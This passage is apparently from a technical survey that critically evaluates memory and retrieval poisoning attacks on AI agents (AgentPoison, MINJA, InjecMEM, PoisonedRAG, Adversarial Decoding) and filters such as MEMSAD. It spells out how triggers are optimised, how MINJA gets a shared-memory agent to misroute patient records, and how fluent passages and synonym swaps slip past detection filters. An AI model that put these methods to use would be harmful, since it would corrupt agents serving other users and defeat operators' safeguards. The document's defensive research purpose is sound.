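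At the threshold described above, the filter flagged 1.2% of random documents and 1.1% of overviews and definitions, which one might expect to match many queries. It also flagged 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that appear in the most results. These hubs must account for most of the 1.2%, so the false alarms fall mainly on the documents that users see most often. Holding those back could harm search much more than holding back 1.2% of documents at random.

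At the main test setting, the filter caught every topic hub on four encoders but only 58% of them on E5.

This depends on the saved queries resembling the real ones. Pathak and Sharma's test was favourable in this respect because the attacker and the defender drew their queries from the same data sets, split evenly within each topic, although they had no queries in common. The filter's score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the count over all queries when about half of the available queries were saved, and 0.98 when all of them were.

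The attacker does better when the defender has fewer saved queries. In the later paper, Pathak and Sharma combined the filter with two checks for groups of similar uploads and attacked single questions with ten documents each. The attacker held 4.4 of the top ten places when the defender had 5,570 saved queries, and 8.8 when the defender had 1,114.

An operator without query logs can use stored documents as probes, as Cisco's scanner does by default. But Li, Zhou and colleagues found that queries from different data sets cluster in similar regions of the embedding space, away from the documents. A passage aimed at those regions could appear in the results for most real questions but few document probes.

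Borrowed queries are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real ones. When Zhang and colleagues built their hub from another data set's video captions, it ranked first for 35.8% of the test captions. When they built it from text from a collection of bird photographs, it ranked first for 4.8%. A defender who borrows queries presumably faces a similar loss. If a language model writes synthetic queries from the stored documents, they will rarely cover questions that no document answers, which are the questions where a poisoned passage has the least competition.

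An assistant's memory is a closer match because the operator can save the same user's past queries. MEMSAD, a filter for memory entries, relies on these queries.

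## Scoring new memory entries against past queries

An assistant with long-term memory can compare each new entry with the questions its user has already asked. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) treats unusual closeness to past queries as a sign of poisoning and rejects entries that show it before the system stores them. Its tests use simplified versions of three published attacks.

### Three attacks on memory

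AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), is a backdoor attack on agents, which are assistants that take actions as well as answer questions. The attacker adds a few entries directly to the store. Each has a key, made of an ordinary query plus a trigger phrase, and a value that demonstrates a harmful action. The attack has no effect until someone's query contains the trigger, so the attacker also needs a way to get the phrase into the query.

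A gradient-guided search looks for a trigger that moves any query containing it into an empty part of embedding space. It minimizes

−(average distance from triggered queries to the centres of clean clusters) + λ × (average distance from triggered queries to their own mean)

The first term pushes triggered queries away from clean entries, and the second pulls the triggered queries into a tight group. A new query with the trigger then lands among the poisoned keys, with almost no clean keys nearby. The search also limits how improbable the triggered query may be under GPT-2. In practice this limit is a preference, because the search samples replacement tokens and favours those that keep the query probable.

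Chen and colleagues attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that managed health records. They counted retrieval as successful only if every returned entry was poisoned, and this happened for 81% of triggered queries on average. In 59% of those cases the agent chose the attacker's action.

The limit on improbable text lowered the average perplexity of triggered queries from 36.6 to 14.8 on the driving agent, but only from 81.8 to 76.6 on the question-answering agent. On the health-records agent, where one trigger was "mitchell stadiums", it lowered perplexity from 955 to 505, which is still very high.

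Chen and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter. On the driving agent, the filter cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that produces gibberish, from around 40% to 4.6%. AgentPoison still achieved its final effect in 47.2% of cases, compared with 55–60% without a filter. On the question-answering agent, AgentPoison succeeded in 61.2% of cases with the filter and 59–73% without. Any wrong or unhelpful answer counted as a success on this agent, which got at least a third of the questions wrong even without an attack. A plot shows that the perplexities of triggered and ordinary queries overlap almost completely, but Chen and colleagues don't report the filter's threshold or false-positive rate.

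This filter scored incoming queries, not stored entries. A poisoned entry's key contains the same trigger, so it would probably score about the same. If the filter scored the key and value together, the value would dilute the trigger's effect on the score.

MINJA needs no access to the store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assume only that the attacker can use an agent whose users share one memory. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records:

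1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now saved under B.
2. The agent reasons that it should look up B, does so, and stores the question along with its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter notes. The agent retrieves its own earlier entries and copies the redirection from them.
4. In the end the question contains no note at all, but the stored reasoning still sends A's questions to B.

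Across three agents, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended reasoning. When Dong and colleagues then asked new questions about the victim, 76.8% of the responses contained the harmful reasoning. The key of a finished entry is an ordinary question, so neither its wording nor its embedding needs to be unusual. Dong and colleagues conclude from a plot of the embeddings that similarity filters cannot separate poisoned entries from clean ones, but they did not run such a filter.

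*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes a single message with two parts. An "anchor" lists words and subtopics that users are likely to mention, such as "symptom" and "treatment" for health. A short command then makes the language model give an output chosen by the attacker. A gradient-guided search optimizes the command to work at many positions in long prompts. On a memory system called MemoryOS, the retriever returned the entry for 61% of first queries on the topic and for 35% of the first fifty. When the entry was retrieved, the model gave the attacker's output 77% of the time. The long anchor would dilute the effect of an improbable command on the perplexity score for the whole entry.

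A more recent attack, *MemIncept*, spreads the harmful content over several entries and evolves them to stay close in meaning to the victim's likely queries.

### How the filter scores an entry

Gowda's filter keeps a rolling history of queries. For a new entry c, it calculates the cosine similarity to every query in the history and combines the highest value with the average:

s(c) = ½ × (highest cosine) + ½ × (average cosine)

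The highest value is meant to catch entries aimed at one question, while the average is meant to catch those aimed at many. The filter sets its threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of a sample of clean entries (50 in the main test). If the clean scores have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.48.

| Entry | Cosines to four past queries | Highest | Average | Score | Result |
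|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | Rejected |
| B | 0.70, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Stored |

Scoring an entry takes about a millisecond and needs no information about how often the retriever has returned it, so the filter suits a store that grows one entry at a time.

### What the theorem proves

Gowda argues that an attacker cannot evade this kind of filter without paying for it in retrieval. Let e be the embedding of the new entry, scaled to norm 1, and let q* be the past query closest to it. Their similarity is

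R(e) = e·E(q*)

Suppose a detector's score is D(e) = g(R(e)), where g always increases with R. By the chain rule,

∇D(e) = g′(R(e)) × ∇R(e)

Since g′ is positive, the two gradients point in the same direction. Any small move of the embedding that lowers the suspicion score must therefore also lower the similarity to q*, and a large enough drop makes the entry lose its rank for that query. Gowda calls this gradient coupling. If the score is the highest cosine, D and R are the same number, and the theorem amounts to little more than the fact that this number cannot both fall and stay the same.

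The filter in the tests uses the combined score, for which the theorem doesn't hold. Entries A and B in the table are equally close to the first query, but B passes because it is further from the other three. An attacker interested only in the first query can change A into B without moving further from that query. Gowda claims that a weaker form of coupling still holds as long as the gradients of the two halves of the score don't conflict too much. The proof assumes that if two gradients have a positive dot product, every move that lowers one score also lowers the other, but that is true only when the gradients are parallel.

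The theorem is also about a past query, not the future query that the attacker is targeting. Suppose the closest past query and the victim's coming query are 40° apart, and a poisoned entry lies halfway between them. Its cosine to each is 0.94. If the attacker moves the entry to the far side of the victim's query, 60° from the past query, its cosine to the past query falls to 0.50 but its cosine to the victim's query stays at 0.94. Gowda's proof that the filter will detect certain entries explicitly assumes that the victim's query is already in the history. This assumption is least likely to hold when a user asks their first question on a new subject.

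Even when the query is in the history, the filter has the same problem as distance filters on document stores, because useful memories are also close to the query. A poisoned entry with the same embedding as the best clean match gets the same score, so the filter can't block one and keep the other. In agents that use past queries as keys, an entry's highest cosine is exactly 1 if the history already includes the query that produced it, whether or not the entry is poisoned.

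Gowda's detection guarantee does not cover this case. It applies only to entries that are closer to the victim's query than every clean reference entry by more than two standard deviations plus the error in the threshold. The proof also assumes that the closest clean entry is near the threshold, which is false when the store has nothing on the subject. If the closest clean entry has a cosine of 0.20 to the query and the poisoned one has 0.45, the margin of 0.25 is ample, but the poisoned entry is still below a threshold of 0.48.

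### Detection rates

The main test used 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, preferences and calendar events, and the small encoder MiniLM.

| Attack | Poisoned entries | Caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, history of ordinary queries | 5 | 0% | 0.870 |
| AgentPoison, history of queries with the trigger | 5 | 100% | 1.000 |
| MINJA | 10 | 40% | 0.914 |
| InjecMEM | 15 | 20% | 0.816 |

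The filter works against AgentPoison if the history includes queries containing the trigger. AgentPoison's entries had a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to ordinary queries and 0.78 to queries containing the trigger, and the threshold was between 0.43 and 0.48. But a defender normally first sees the trigger when someone uses it, after the poisoned entry is already in the store. Triggered queries in the history could therefore help only with a later scan or a repeat of the same attack.

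There are so few poisoned entries that a single one changes the detection rate by 7 to 20 percentage points. Other tables in the same paper list detection rates of 80% and 100% for MINJA, with the same store size and threshold rule. Gowda attributes some of this variation to different sets of poisoned entries and different calibration. For InjecMEM, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across six encoders.

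The false-positive rates also conflict. In the main test, the filter flagged no clean entries. In a test of different query histories, also with 1,000 entries, it flagged 9.0% or 13.8% of clean entries even when the queries matched the subject of the store. It flagged 37% when only half the queries matched and 95% when the queries were random. Clean entries score low against unrelated queries, which presumably makes the threshold so low that nearly every entry exceeds it once the real queries arrive. This could happen with a new user or one who takes up a new subject.

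The filter ranked entries better than the covariance test, which had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.69 here and flagged 96% of clean entries. Memory entries are so varied that many clean ones look like outliers. Another method uses all the query similarities, weighting the highest ones most. It ranked MINJA entries better than Gowda's score did (0.969 against 0.914) but ranked entries from the other two attacks worse.

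These figures may be weak evidence about the published attacks. Gowda's version of InjecMEM used 15 entries built from eight templates, while Tian and colleagues used one entry with an optimized command. In a test with GPT-4o-mini as an agent with five tools, Gowda's MINJA and InjecMEM entries never triggered the harmful action in 50 queries, although the retriever returned each attack's entries for five queries. When asked to classify entries, GPT-4o-mini also identified every poisoned one, with no false alarms. Gowda explains that the entries contained openly suspicious phrases such as "override all safety checks". By contrast, Dong and colleagues describe a finished MINJA entry as having an ordinary question and reasoning that fits the task.

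The synthetic store is another limitation. Gowda's check on real data used 82 passages linked to Natural Questions and filled the rest of the store with synthetic entries. In that check, the retriever returned MINJA entries for 58% of queries, compared with 14% in the main test, and never returned InjecMEM entries.

### Replacing words with synonyms

The theorem describes an embedding that moves smoothly, but each edit an attacker makes to the text causes the embedding to jump. Gowda tested an attacker who knows the threshold and swaps words for synonyms, each time choosing the swap that lowers the suspicion score most while keeping the entry in the top results. With about four or five swaps per entry, the reported evasion rate was 100% for AgentPoison, 80% for MINJA and 100% for InjecMEM. The share of queries that retrieved a poisoned entry did not change.

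Gowda presents this as a loophole in the theorem and gives a bound to explain it. If one swap moves the embedding by at most ε, then r swaps change the similarity to any query by at most r × ε. With ε = 0.004 and 5.1 swaps, the limit is 0.02, which is often too little to affect an entry's rank.

However, the same limit applies to the suspicion score. An entry that scored 0.60 before the swaps would still score at least 0.58 afterwards, well above a threshold of 0.48. If the limit holds, the swaps can bring an entry below the threshold only if its original score was within 0.02 of it.

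Many of the entries counted as evasions may have passed the filter without the swaps. In the main test, the filter had already missed 100% of AgentPoison entries, 60% of MINJA entries and 80% of InjecMEM entries. If the evasion rate is the share of edited entries that pass, the swaps added nothing for AgentPoison and 20 percentage points for each of the others. However, a plot elsewhere in the paper contradicts this reading by showing that the filter catches every unedited entry.

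In the paper's main text, 80% of MINJA entries evade the filter after the synonym swaps, but in an appendix the filter still catches 80% of them. It also still catches every AgentPoison entry if the history contains the trigger. Gowda notes that the edited MINJA entries meet the condition for guaranteed detection, with a margin of 0.13 when 0.08 was needed. If so, none of them should have evaded the filter. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that synonyms defeat the filter in general, though they can clearly help an attacker whose entries score just above the threshold.

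As a partial remedy, Gowda adds a check for unusual letter combinations, which do change when words are replaced with synonyms. This raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from 0% to 40% for the edited ones. The comparison doesn't include false positives, and legitimate memory entries full of names and file paths may well contain unusual letter combinations too.

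### The perfect composite

The paper's abstract reports that "composite defenses" caught every attack without flagging a single clean entry. The main comparison gives these results:

| Filter | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | Clean entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules that match suspicious phrases | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Similarity to 16 fixed queries | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
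| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The main text defines the composite as a weighted vote of the first three filters, which do not include MEMSAD. An appendix withdraws this definition and instead defines the composite as rejecting an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the 16-query filter flags it.

Neither definition of the composite fits the results. Under the weighted vote, the watermark has a weight of 0.5 and the total must exceed 0.5, so a second filter must also flag the entry. If each filter votes yes or no, the other two together can flag at most 47% of MINJA entries. Under the appendix's rule, the composite must flag at least the 1% of clean entries that the 16-query filter flags, so its false positive rate can't be 0%.

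The perfect detection rates don't measure MEMSAD's performance either, since the watermark achieves them alone. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the system adds to every legitimate entry, and the filter rejects entries without it. This can stop someone who writes directly to the store, but not MINJA, in which the agent writes the poisoned entry and the system would watermark it like any other. Gowda acknowledges this and credits MEMSAD with the composite's perfect result on MINJA, but MEMSAD caught only 40% of those entries.

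### When the system rewrites entries

Gowda also ran the attacks against Mem0, which uses a language model to extract and rephrase facts before storing them. The table shows how often the retriever returned a poisoned entry.

| Attack | Store that keeps the original text | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 14% | 0% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 5% |

AgentPoison depends on an exact sequence of tokens, which the rewriting removed. Tian and colleagues likewise designed InjecMEM for systems that keep the original text, and left attacks on systems that rewrite it to future work. Rewriting is slow, at about three seconds per entry, but here it protected against AgentPoison better than the filter could with a history of ordinary queries.

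Rewriting protects much less against a plainly worded instruction, because it is meant to preserve meaning. In the MemoryDojo tests, which included no filters, Mem0 still stored some version of such an instruction in 61% of runs. When Yang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the instruction, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs, the storage rate rose to 77%. The share of later tasks in which the assistant carried out the instruction rose from 8% to 21%.

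Perplexity is unlikely to be very informative about an entry that a model has rewritten. Rewriting should have less effect on the entry's similarity to past queries, since the subject stays the same, but that similarity was a weak signal even before the rewrite.

A poisoned entry that the filter misses can also lead to more poisoned entries. When an assistant retrieves the entry and acts on it, the system may store a record of what it did, and this record can contain the instruction. With the revised instructions on Mem0, 46% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one entry that the system had created or altered after the original attack. A filter has to evaluate each of these as a new entry, written by the assistant during an ordinary task.

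Gowda simulated this kind of spread among 20 agents that shared a memory containing five poisoned entries. With the usual threshold of two standard deviations, the poison reached every agent as quickly as with no filter, though the number of new poisoned entries fell from 23 to 18. A threshold of one standard deviation stopped the spread, even though the filter removed only two of the five original entries. It is unclear why the other three did no harm. In a separate test on 200 entries, the stricter threshold flagged 10% of the clean ones.

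## Optimized passages constrained to read fluently

Perplexity filters use models that anyone can download, so an attacker can run the same model while writing a passage and reject wording with high perplexity. Many texts have nearly the same embedding, and some are far more fluent than others, so a search that also accounts for fluency often finds one that passes the filter.

Constraining optimized text to read fluently is an older idea than attacks on RAG. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) generated texts that language-processing models score as similar to an unrelated target, and showed that such texts could evade a perplexity filter.

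### Adding the filter's score to the search

Without a constraint, the search maximizes m·E(a), where m is the average query embedding and E(a) is the passage's embedding. Attackers have made the result more fluent in four ways:

- **Penalty.** The search maximizes m·E(a) − λ log PPL(a), where λ sets how much similarity the attacker will give up for fluency.
- **Probable tokens only.** The objective stays the same, but the search considers only replacement tokens that a language model finds likely at that position. AgentPoison's limit on its trigger phrases works in much the same way. A likely token can still make the words after it unlikely, so this doesn't guarantee a low perplexity for the whole passage.
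- **Ceiling.** The search maximizes m·E(a) but discards any candidate whose perplexity exceeds a limit.
- **Generation from left to right.** A language model proposes several probable next tokens, and the search keeps the continuations that bring the text closest to the target queries.

Suppose a filter flags perplexities above 100 and the search has to choose between three candidates:

| Candidate | Similarity | Perplexity | Score, λ = 0.005 | Score, λ = 0.02 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
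|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 3,000 | 0.860 | 0.740 | 0.099 |
| B | 0.86 | 90 | 0.838 | 0.770 | 0.410 |
| C | 0.80 | 30 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.460 |

The weakest penalty selects A, which the filter catches. The strongest selects C, which passes but gives up more similarity than necessary. The middle one selects B, as would a perplexity ceiling of 100. A ceiling therefore suits an attacker who knows roughly what the threshold is. Otherwise, the attacker can aim for the average perplexity of public text of the same kind, since a threshold that low would reject too much legitimate text for any operator to use.

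### The fluent variants of GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three variants of GASLITE on the encoder E5, with ten passages per topic. One combines the penalty with the restriction to probable tokens, and another uses only the restriction. The third has no fluency constraint and instead shortens the optimized part of the passage from 100 tokens to ten.

The filter deleted every passage with a higher perplexity than any clean passage, so it had no false positives. It worked well against standard GASLITE, which reached the top ten for 70% of unseen queries without it. The published paper reports that all three variants kept most of their success after filtering, but an earlier version reported that the variant with the penalty kept roughly half. That variant therefore probably reaches the top ten for between 35% and 70% of queries after filtering.

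A threshold that flags no clean text is lenient. A stricter one would presumably catch more passages from the two simpler variants, whose perplexities were slightly higher, but it would do little against the variant with the penalty. Ben-Tov and Sharif set that penalty to bring passages to the average perplexity of clean text, and the perplexity distributions of the passages and clean text overlapped completely.

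The ten-token variant seems to pass because normal text lowers the passage's average perplexity. One of its passages opens with a normal sentence insulting Harry Potter and ends with the gibberish "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". The opening sentence is about twice as long as the ending. A filter that scores short windows would probably detect such passages better.

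The variant with the penalty produces text closer to English. Its Harry Potter passage includes the sentence "He has just been learning how to fly and fly people." A passage on sandwiches calls them a dessert filling. Most of the phrases are plausible alone, but the passages make no sense, and a person would notice within a line or two.

Requiring fluent text weakened this attack much less than limiting the embedding norm did, probably because grammar has little effect on similarity, while a smaller norm directly lowers a dot-product score.

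### A perplexity ceiling in Joint-GCG

*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks known questions one at a time, with one poisoned passage for each. A passage consists of a string of optimized tokens, the question itself and a false answer written by a language model. The search for these tokens uses gradients from both the retriever and the model that answers the question, so the same tokens have to help get the passage retrieved and help produce the wrong answer.

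Passages optimized without a fluency constraint are easy to recognize. One claiming that the Californian city of Belmont is now in Alameda County begins "multipart CommandLine empir irrespective Hur homepage solely CentOS Cardiff". Such passages had noticeably higher perplexity than ordinary MS MARCO text. Wang and colleagues then added a limit intended to keep their perplexity within the normal range.

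With the ceiling, the retriever returned the poisoned passage for every MS MARCO question, and the answering model, Qwen2-7B, gave the false answer to 73% of them. Without the ceiling, the attack changed 96% of answers. Passages with no optimized tokens changed 49%. (This baseline is 54% in the paper's text but 49% in three of its tables.)

The ceiling therefore seems to have removed about half of what optimization added. However, the unconstrained search ran for 64 steps and the constrained one for 32, so part of the gap may come from the shorter search.

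This test also gives little evidence of how much the fluency constraint hurts retrieval, because the passages contain the question word for word and the retriever returned nearly all of them before any optimization. The paper doesn't report the value of the ceiling. If it was near the top of the clean range, a filter set to flag 1% of clean passages might still have caught many of the optimized passages.

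### Low perplexity without a fluency term

The embedding-space attack by Li, Lupart and two co-authors does not optimize for fluency, but it lowers perplexity as a side effect. They suggest this comes from the reconstruction model, which turns the optimized embedding back into words. That model was trained on 8.8 million ordinary passages and predicts each token from an embedding of the whole document, whereas HotFlip picks tokens one at a time.

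The researchers attacked an encoder called SimLM. For each of up to 100 queries per test set, they took the top-ranked document, made an adversarial counterpart, and checked whether it reached the top ten for the same query. They computed perplexity with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test set | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, embedding attack | In top ten, HotFlip | In top ten, embedding attack |
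|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 6,033 | 189 | 68% | 43% |
| MS MARCO, 2020 queries | 6,391 | 166 | 62% | 50% |
| Natural Questions | 8,022 | 231 | 77% | 49% |
| Quora | 59,469 | 462 | 53% | 32% |
| FiQA (finance) | 6,072 | 159 | 58% | 37% |
| Touché (arguments) | 14,038 | 522 | 45% | 42% |

The embedding attack reached the top ten less often than the other method on all six test sets. The two methods were closer in the top 50, where the embedding attack did better on four of the six.

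Its perplexities are lower than HotFlip's, but a score of 231 is still high for a passage of encyclopedia text. Clean passages from one question set averaged 13.3 under Llama-2-7B. A smaller model would give them higher scores, but their average would be unlikely to reach 231.

Li and Lupart show that a perplexity filter struggles to separate their documents from clean ones, but they tested this on Quora, where the stored texts are questions averaging 11 words. Text that short has high perplexity even when it is clean. A filter would probably do much better on Natural Questions, where passages average 79 words.

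These documents also contain no message, because the attack is meant to fill the results with useless text. An attacker who wanted to plant an answer would have to add it to the document, which would change both the embedding and the perplexity.

### Adversarial Decoding

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, generate passages from left to right. The passage opens with a fixed message, and a language model then proposes likely next tokens. The search scores every extended text, keeps the best ones and repeats, a procedure called beam search. The score is, apart from weights,

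average cosine between the passage and the target queries + r(a)

The second term, r(a), measures readability. The search asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no":

r(a) = (z_yes − z_no) / (z_yes + z_no)

A cap on r(a) stops the search from giving up similarity to make an already readable passage more so.

The attacker needs the encoder's embeddings but not its weights, because the search measures each candidate's similarity directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. The attacker doesn't need access to the defender's filter either. In the tests, the search used one Llama model to judge readability, while the filters used GPT-4o and a different Llama model.

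The main test targeted ten brands, including Netflix, Tesla and PayPal. For each brand, Zhang and colleagues wrote a few passages with instructions for the answering model to express an opinion about it, and tested them on 20 MS MARCO queries that mention the brand. They compared the results with those of BEAST, an earlier beam-search method for attacking chatbots, which they adapted to retrieval. BEAST also takes its tokens from a language model's proposals but has no readability term.

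| Method and encoder | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Decoding, Contriever | 18.4% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| BEAST, Contriever | 24.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial Decoding, GTE-Qwen2 | 7.0% | 23.5% | 41.0% |
| BEAST, GTE-Qwen2 | 7.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |

Requiring the passages to be readable lowered the rate at which they reached the top ten by about six percentage points on Contriever, but did not lower it on GTE-Qwen2, an encoder built on a large language model. When the poisoned passage was among the top five, the answering models' outputs expressed the attacker's negative opinion in 57% to 78% of cases.

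In a second test, Zhang and colleagues took 20 false articles from a public collection of misinformation, added a short optimized ending to each, and tested each article on ten unseen queries about the same topic. The endings raised the share of queries with the article in the top ten from 8.5% to 39.0% on Contriever, and from 18.0% to 48.5% on GTE-Qwen2. GTE-Qwen2 often returned the unmodified articles too, so an attacker whose text is already relevant to the queries may need little optimization.

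### Probable text and readable text

Zhang and colleagues compared a perplexity filter with a readability filter, which asks GPT-4o to rate each text from 0 to 5. They set each filter to catch 80% of the poisoned passages and measured how many unpoisoned MS MARCO passages it flagged.

| Poisoned passages | Honest passages flagged by perplexity | Honest passages flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
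| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

The perplexity filter does about equally well on passages from BEAST and Adversarial Decoding, but a person would see the difference at once. One BEAST passage contains the sentence "Can I Xbox Xbox my controller to Xbox One?" The corresponding sentence from Adversarial Decoding is "Can I get my controller and play Xbox games?"

Low perplexity means only that the tokens are easy to predict, not that the sentences make sense. After several mentions of Xbox, another "Xbox" is easy to predict whether or not it belongs in the sentence, so BEAST's text is fairly probable but unreadable. A perfectly clear sentence, such as "Dr Okonkwo moved Tuesday's infusion to Leeds", can also be hard to predict, as many memory entries are.

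The readability filter fails against Adversarial Decoding because the attack optimizes for almost the same judgement that the filter makes. Its 63.3% is only a little better than guessing, since a filter that flagged 80% of all texts at random would also catch 80% of the poisoned ones. Poisoned passages are also hard to tell apart from legitimate MS MARCO passages, which are extracts from web pages and sometimes run on without punctuation or stop mid-sentence. A readability filter might do better on a company's edited manuals.

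Perplexity remains the better signal against Adversarial Decoding. At the tested setting, a perplexity threshold that catches 80% of its passages also flags 17% of honest ones. An operator scanning all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would have to discard or review about 1.5 million honest ones, too many for a full scan to be useful. If the operator checked only ten retrieved passages per query, the same threshold would remove one or two honest results, which might be tolerable for sensitive questions.

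All four rates may rest on very few texts. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many honest passages they used, but each rate is a multiple of 1/30. If there were only 30, the difference between 13.3% and 16.7% is one passage, and a true false-positive rate of nearly 10% could still have produced the 0.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also generated texts at several levels of readability and had GPT-4o and three student volunteers rate them. For texts at the cap, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.1 out of 5 and the students' averaged 3.9. People rating text for readability alone are evidently more forgiving than the GPT-4o filter, so an occasional manual review may be easier to pass.

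### Lowering perplexity by repetition

Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model predicts each token from everything before it. Names, refrains and standard clauses recur in training text, so the model learns to assign high probability to the same continuation when a phrase reappears.

Suppose a string of gibberish has a perplexity of 5,000, and the model gives every token in later copies a probability of 0.9. With k copies, the perplexity is

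exp((1/k) × [ln 5,000 + (k − 1) × ln(1/0.9)])

| Copies | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 |

Three copies of the gibberish are enough to bring its perplexity below the 20–40 that *Semantic Chameleon* gives as typical for web text. Real models predict each repeat well only after its first few tokens, so perplexity would fall somewhat more slowly. Repetition still lowered the perplexity of malicious passages below the average for clean ones in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

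A search can produce repetitive text without being instructed to. Repeating "Netflix" makes a passage more similar to queries about Netflix and also makes the next "Netflix" more probable, so it raises both parts of the score. This probably explains BEAST's repetitive style. But repetition alone is not enough for retrieval. When Zhang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for passages full of the brand name, the passages reached Contriever's top ten for only 8% of queries.

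A defender who looks for repeated text can catch it easily. A filter that scores short windows measures the first copy at its full perplexity. A filter could also flag text with unusually low perplexity, but it would also flag licence terms, forms and standard email footers.

### What the constraint costs the attacker

Few tests change only the fluency constraint, so it is hard to give a single number for how much it reduces retrieval success. On Contriever, a single standard GASLITE passage reached the top ten for nearly all queries on a topic, while several passages from Adversarial Decoding did so for 60.8%. But Adversarial Decoding ranked passages by cosine similarity, so its passages couldn't benefit from embeddings with large norms as GASLITE's did. It also used shorter optimized text and different queries.

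Making passages fluent doesn't have to take more computing time. Adversarial Decoding takes under two minutes per passage on one data-centre graphics card, compared with roughly an hour for standard GASLITE on a consumer card. Adversarial Decoding chooses each token once, while a gradient-guided search revisits the same positions repeatedly. The embedding-space attack is about as fast as Adversarial Decoding, excluding the time to train a reconstruction model once for each encoder.

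Gradient-guided searches that use a language model need extra preparation, because the language model and the encoder usually split text into different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif trained a new copy of GPT-2 on the encoder's vocabulary. Joint-GCG learns a mapping between the two vocabularies, which takes about two hours for each pair of models. An attacker only has to do either step once and can then produce any number of passages.

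Requiring fluency may weaken an attack most by reducing the number of queries one passage can cover. A passage that has to match questions about mortgages, flowers and basketball needs vocabulary from all three topics, and few fluent texts contain it. The tests of GASLITE's fluent variants and Adversarial Decoding covered one topic at a time, and the perplexity ceiling in Joint-GCG was tested on single questions.

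Li and Lupart attempted a broad attack by making counterparts of the most central documents in a collection. They report success similar to HotFlip's, and a high success rate on Touché with only about 38 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the collection. However, they count a query as successfully attacked if a poisoned document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant one. Touché queries have 19 relevant documents on average, and the lowest of these can be far down the list.

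### Traces that remain

A fluency constraint changes a passage's wording but does not change other signals. A filter that counts how often each passage is retrieved is as effective against fluent passages as against gibberish, provided the retriever returns both equally often.

A fluency term doesn't limit the norm, so the norm can also stay high. To pass both a perplexity filter and a norm filter on a dot-product retriever, an attacker would need passages that are fluent and have a low norm, and fewer texts meet both constraints than either one alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested fluency on E5, which uses cosine similarity, and the norm penalty on Contriever-MS, so it is unknown how effective the attack would remain under both constraints.

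Some words still make these passages detectable. One sentence from Adversarial Decoding mentions Netflix six times in 32 words. Counting keywords would catch it, but would also flag a lot of legitimate marketing copy. GMTP also did well against Adversarial Decoding, though in a test with only five passages.

Fluent passages still depend on the encoder they were optimized against. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs transfer poorly to other encoders and suggest that a defence could use this. For example, a system could rank results with two encoders and distrust a passage that only one of them ranks highly. An attacker who knew both encoders could optimize a passage against both, and a passage that is truly relevant to the question would rank well with either.

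Random changes to the text can also weaken optimized passages. Wang and colleagues tested a defence called SmoothLLM, which randomly changes 5% of the input before the answering model reads it. On Contriever-MS, this cut the share of changed answers from 94% to 53% with one answering model and from 96% to 56% with another. Without the defence, passages with no optimized tokens had changed 51% and 49% of answers, so the random changes undid most of what the optimization had added. When there was no attack, the defence lowered the share of correct answers by five percentage points. The optimized passages in this test were gibberish. Fluent ones may be less affected, since they may depend less on an exact sequence of tokens.

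## Poisoned passages written by a language model

An attacker who wants fluent text can have a language model write the passage instead of running a token search. Against a single known question, this works about as well as gradient-guided search and needs no access to the encoder. The passage usually passes a perplexity filter, and in some collections it has lower perplexity than the legitimate passages.

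### A question followed by a false answer

To make their PoisonedRAG passages, Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the target question and the false answer, and asked for a text of about 30 words that would lead to that answer. They then showed the text to a language model with no other context and asked the question. If the model didn't give the false answer, they generated a new text. This took fewer than three attempts on average. For the question about OpenAI's chief executive, GPT-4 wrote a short news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple for OpenAI in 2024.

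The second step was to paste the question in front of this text, so that the question gets the passage retrieved and the news item changes the answer.

The main test covered 100 questions from each of three sets, with five poisoned passages per question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the false answer.

| Poisoned passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
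|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then false text | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| HotFlip tokens, then false text | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Gibberish from the 2023 attack alone | 1% | 1% | 3% |

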